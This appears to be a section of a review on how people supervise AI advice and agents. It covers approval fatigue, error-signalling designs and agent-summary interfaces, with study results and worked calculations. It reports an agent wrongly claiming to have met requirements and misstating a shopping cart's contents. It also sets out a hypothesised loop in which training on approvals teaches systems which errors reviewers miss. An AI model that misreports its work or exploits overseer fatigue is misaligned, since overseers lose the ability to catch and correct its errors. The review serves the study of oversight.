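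Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each has a 1% chance of a serious mistake. Without any review, about 33% of tasks will include at least one. If the user catches 90% of the mistakes, the figure falls to 4%. If she grows tired of the requests and catches only 30%, it rises to 24%. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that she can recognise each one when the agent asks, which is optimistic.)

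Mitchell and colleagues call this tiredness "approval fatigue". The user is trying to finish her own work while supervising the agent, and each request interrupts her. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. According to research they cite, even experienced programmers take shortcuts. They assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover a mistake.

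The paper's boldest claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". This combines two distinct effects, fatigue and loss of skill. Fatigue builds up during a session, and rest should relieve most of it. Loss of skill takes longer. A programmer who spends a year approving code may become worse at writing it, and then worse at spotting its faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The better a machine does the routine work, the less practice its operator gets for handling its rare failures.

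The evidence for these effects in people who supervise AI agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about older automation and chatbots, a few studies of programmers, and people's own accounts of losing concentration. They ran no experiment themselves. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people would miss more of an agent's mistakes. The argument about fatigue still seems strong, because it depends only on the familiar fact that people stop reading a message they have seen many times.

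They also describe a feedback loop, which remains a hypothesis. Developers can treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training may favour agents that produce short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Training on these approvals would also teach the system which errors people miss.

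Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people will fail to learn it. Another objection is that better agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated agents reliable enough to do without it, and that rules require oversight now. They say less about how results could improve while oversight gets worse. If the agent in the example made a serious mistake in only 0.1% of steps, about 4% of tasks would contain such a mistake even if nobody reviewed them, the same as for the older agent with an alert user.

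It can be unclear who is to blame when a user approves an agent's harmful action. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she had the power to stop it, since the agent asked her. But it is doubtful that she had enough information if the request was one line long and its consequences depended on thirty earlier steps. A court might still hold her responsible, as courts do with lawyers who sign documents they have not read.

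Agents that do legal work from start to finish combine the two problems. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, warns that hiding the middle steps will lead even careful people to miss things. A lawyer who uses such an agent can read every case its brief cites, but she can't tell from the brief which cases the agent found and left out, and her opponent may use one of them.

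## Which designs help people find and correct errors?

People can miss an AI's error because nothing makes them doubt the answer, because checking it would take too long, or because they see the answer before they can think of their own. Designers have tried to remove each of these obstacles.

A fair test of such a design must measure how people handle right advice as well as wrong advice. The earlier reviewer keeps 95% of right advice and corrects 30% of errors, so if the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, she makes 885 right decisions. Suppose a warning makes her reject ten percentage points more of everything, so that she keeps 85% of right advice and corrects 40% of errors. She now fixes ten more errors but overturns 90 more right answers, and makes 805 right decisions. A useful design improves discrimination, which means it increases rejection of wrong advice much more than rejection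 of right advice.

### Marking the doubtful figure

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, in spring 2023, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool that gave no sources. The AI users took 1.6 minutes per choice, and the search engine users took 3.4. On four easy pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time.

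For the fifth pair of cars, the AI tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats folded down. Only 47% of AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of ordinary search users. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again, and AI users rated their results as no less reliable than search users did.

In the second experiment, 120 people received an AI tool, and only the colours in its answers differed between groups. One group saw plain text. Another saw a figure marked in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less while writing. This probability measures how likely the model was to continue the text with that figure rather than something else. A third group saw the same red marks, with the remaining figures in green.

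On the hard pair, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy pairs was high in all three groups, so the marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both colours and began by asking for the whole comparison at once also followed up more often when the first answer was wrong. The 31 people who got a wrong first answer asked 15 follow-up questions, while the 24 who got a right one asked 5.

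People who saw the colours usually made at least one more query on the hard pair. They also rated the experience slightly lower, at 3.7 to 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2, though this difference could be due to chance.

But Spatharioti and colleagues designed their experiment so that the marks would work. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the hard pair. The wrong figures therefore tended to appear in red, and anyone who asked again could get the right ones. In ordinary use, a second answer may repeat the first mistake. A model can also be confident in a wrong figure. For example, it might give a high probability to the cargo space with the seats up, because that is a real measurement that appears on many web pages.

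Even with this help, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car, compared with 7% of those who used ordinary search in the first experiment. The two experiments used different models, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

A signal based on what people later correct might be better. In a study of programmers that Spatharioti and colleagues cite, marking the code that people were likely to edit worked better than marking the code that the model gave a low probability.

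### A traffic light for doctors

Other signals rate a whole recommendation. After their first trial, in which doctors did worse when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong, Qazi and colleagues ran a second trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light beside each recommendation that rated its accuracy.

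Three language models supplied the ratings. Before enrolling anyone, Qazi and colleagues registered a plan to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three would be the adviser itself. Under the plan, the light would turn red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, and green only if all three were 100% confident. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 85%, an average confidence of 80% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

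Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from signals a doctor can read in a second. If the two trials were comparable, it would make up about half of the 14-point gap between the groups in the first trial.

The headline figure combines cases with sound advice and cases with planted errors. Doctors may have rejected more bad advice, or a reassuring light may have made them more willing to use good advice. The figure also combines the effect of the lights with that of the test result. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so any test result above 50% would have overstated how reliable that advice was.

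Other models may also notice planted errors more easily than natural ones. Language models learn from much the same text, so when one makes a mistake of its own, the others may make the same one and rate the wrong answer highly.

### Warnings, hedges and known weaknesses

An AI can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with 404 people and a fictional AI search engine. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. For some participants, half of its answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

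People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Automatically rejecting hedged answers would therefore not have improved accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, people would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Since accuracy rose, they must have rejected more wrong answers than right ones. The most likely reason is that even randomly placed hedges led some of them to look the answer up.

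Random hedges work less well when the AI is more accurate. Suppose they lead people to correct 10 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers but keep 3 points fewer of its right ones. People's overall accuracy would then rise by 3.5 points if the AI were right half the time, but fall by 1.7 points if it were right 90% of the time.

Hedges that match the model's real confidence are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected how likely the model was to be right.

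ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes did not detectably help readers of its article on trickle-down economics. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice also did not detectably change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

Cabrera and colleagues, who ran the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, also told some people where the AI tended to fail. These descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a doctor who knows that a system often gets children's doses wrong can check those doses closely and spend less time on the rest. However, someone must first find out where the system fails, and the description may become outdated when the company updates the model.

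More conspicuous warnings can change behaviour without improving judgement. Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to solve logic problems and make numerical estimates with AI advice. They tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each design reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but the designs generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

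Bo's highlighting resembles that in the car experiment but did not produce the same benefit. One plausible reason is that people in the car experiment could look up the correct value for a cargo figure marked in red with a second query. Readers who see a highlighted word in a logical argument know to be careful, but they still have to solve the problem themselves.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

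Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested how the effort of checking affects over-reliance, using mazes and a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, explanations in these five studies with 731 people reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

The earlier calculation about opening links compared checking an answer with accepting it, but a person can also ignore the advice and do the task herself. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, each error she accepts loses her an hour, and she can do the task herself in five minutes without mistakes. Accepting every answer then loses her an average of six minutes per answer, compared with the five minutes she would spend doing the task. A check that catches 70% of errors takes some time itself, and she still loses an average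 of 1.8 minutes per answer to the errors it misses.

If the check takes one minute, the total is 2.8 minutes and checking is her best choice. If it takes four, the total is 5.8 minutes, and she would do better to work alone, or to accept the answer unchecked if errors are less serious for her. An explanation that leaves the check at four minutes therefore doesn't make checking worthwhile, however clear it is.

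This account helps explain why people so often accept more wrong answers when an AI gives explanations. A fluent paragraph about why a diagnosis fits the symptoms gives the doctor a reason to agree, but she may have to work through the case again to test it. She may need twenty seconds to compare an exact quotation from a guideline with the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise notes that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check.

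The form of an explanation can matter for the same reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several forms with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses increased the risk of following wrong advice. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, whereas a list of alternatives may give the impression that the AI has already considered the objections. But the steps may have improved accuracy by persuading radiologists to accept more correct advice, so the result doesn't prove that they found more errors.

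When the evidence is spread over many documents, people spend much of their effort finding the relevant one. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a display that splits a summary into claims and draws lines from them to supporting or contradicting passages. They compared an ordinary list of documents with two layouts that spread the documents across the screen, one by the part of the summary they relate to and the other by topic. All three had the same links to evidence.

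Both layouts improved overall accuracy and reduced workload. The gains were clearest for finding relevant documents and less clear for judging whether the evidence supported the summary. The topic layout can also show a group of documents that the summary does not cover, which an ordinary citation cannot do.

### Less trust, but no more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed form of source attribution with professional researchers. The system splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches them. It shows the reader which of the answer's claims have support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

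Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other, in random order. The ordinary version also displayed the exact source passage when someone clicked on a sentence, so the experiment tested what PaperTrail's claim matching adds to a fairly good citation.

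| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but they did not edit its text more. The small differences in confidence and in how similar their final text was to the AI's could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more also left more of its text unchanged when they had ordinary citations, but there was almost no such relationship with PaperTrail.

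These results fit well with the explanation that people check less when checking takes more effort. PaperTrail showed more detail, but participants who doubted a claim still had to find the mistake, read the evidence and rewrite the sentence. They had about 20 minutes per draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. One doubted that everything was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

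They also had little reason to make the effort, since they were unpaid and barely knew the papers. A researcher whose name would appear on the text might act on the same doubts.

The experiment doesn't show whether PaperTrail improved discrimination, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited the text, not whether the final version was more accurate. By this measure, a participant who checked ten claims, found them all correct and changed nothing would count as fully reliant, while someone who replaced a correct figure with a wrong one would count as less reliant. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the system and some who couldn't engage with it because of delays. These exclusions make sense for testing what the display can do, but a safeguard particularly needs to help people in a hurry.

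PaperTrail's matching can also fail. It relies on a language model to extract claims, and in tests against two existing collections, it recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other. If it misses an important claim in a paper, it can't warn the reader that the answer omits that claim.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking, instead of making the suggestion easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, with people making decisions about nutrition. The designs delayed the AI's suggestion or required people to commit to an answer before seeing it.

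These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. These ratings matter because users can switch to a product that doesn't make them wait, and a company that measures satisfaction may remove the delay.

Reducing over-reliance could also lead people to reject correct advice, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it whether the AI is right or wrong. And answering first is not much help to people who know little about the subject, as the earlier experiment with freelancers on law, medicine and Lojban showed.

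Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning that they do not much enjoy hard thinking. These people may most need a safeguard, but they can spend a forced pause waiting instead of thinking.

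In another test, an AI showed only part of its solution so that people had to work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the whole solution followed even fewer. This may be because people check more when checking takes less effort, and a complete solution is easier to check than one with gaps.

Making reviewers pause at every recommendation also wastes time on correct ones, so forcing them to think takes much less time per corrected error when something else indicates which recommendations to check. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a one-minute forced judgement on each raises the share of errors that a reviewer corrects from 30% to 50%. She corrects ten more errors in 1,000 extra minutes, or 100 minutes per error. If a warning signal flags 200 recommendations that contain 40 of the errors, pausing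 only for those corrects eight more errors in 200 minutes, or 25 minutes per error. This assumes that she never changes a right answer to a wrong one and reviews the other recommendations as before.

### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's work is harder to check because an error could be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an experimental system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its actions in text and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

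In the first, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this in the record and doubted the result, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

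Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary linked phrases to screenshots. A checklist listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that the family was bringing no guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
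|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best with both correct and wrong answers, which suggests it helped people tell them apart, but it took over two minutes longer. The study was tiny, and each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. An agent with a sensible plan can still fail by reading the wrong line on a price list, and a flowchart doesn't show which line it read.

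For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard record. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the standard record, a difference of two answers out of 48.

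We can work out from the published averages where those two came from. Participants rejected two right answers with the standard record and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new design did not help them catch more errors, but it did help them catch errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

They also became more confident in their mistakes. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the standard record and 4.82 with the new interface. At work, someone with the higher confidence is more likely to move on without looking again or asking a colleague. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in how well the two records support a quick check.

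### A green tick on a wrong answer

The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers added these marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

Any warning signal will miss some errors, and the harm depends on how people treat answers without a warning. Let s be the share of errors that the signal marks. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of errors without any signal. With one, she corrects 60% of the errors it marks but only 10% of the others, because she has come to rely on it. Her overall correction rate is then

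0.6s + 0.1(1 − s)

which exceeds 30% only if the signal marks more than 40% of the errors. A signal that marks 80% would raise her rate to 50%, and one that marks 20% would lower it to 20%. If she stayed as careful as before with unmarked answers, even a poor signal would help her catch more errors.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether people stay careful. In the car experiment, the errors that mattered tended to have a red mark. In the agent study, people caught as many errors with misleading ticks as without ticks, but the interface with ticks also gave them better links to the evidence, which may have offset any harm from the ticks.

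False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a signal marks 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 answers, the signal produces 80 justified warnings and 90 false ones. A user who finds that more than half of the warnings are false may begin to ignore them all.

More ticks do not help people find errors if all the ticks are based on the agent's own account. In the first agent study, one participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two.
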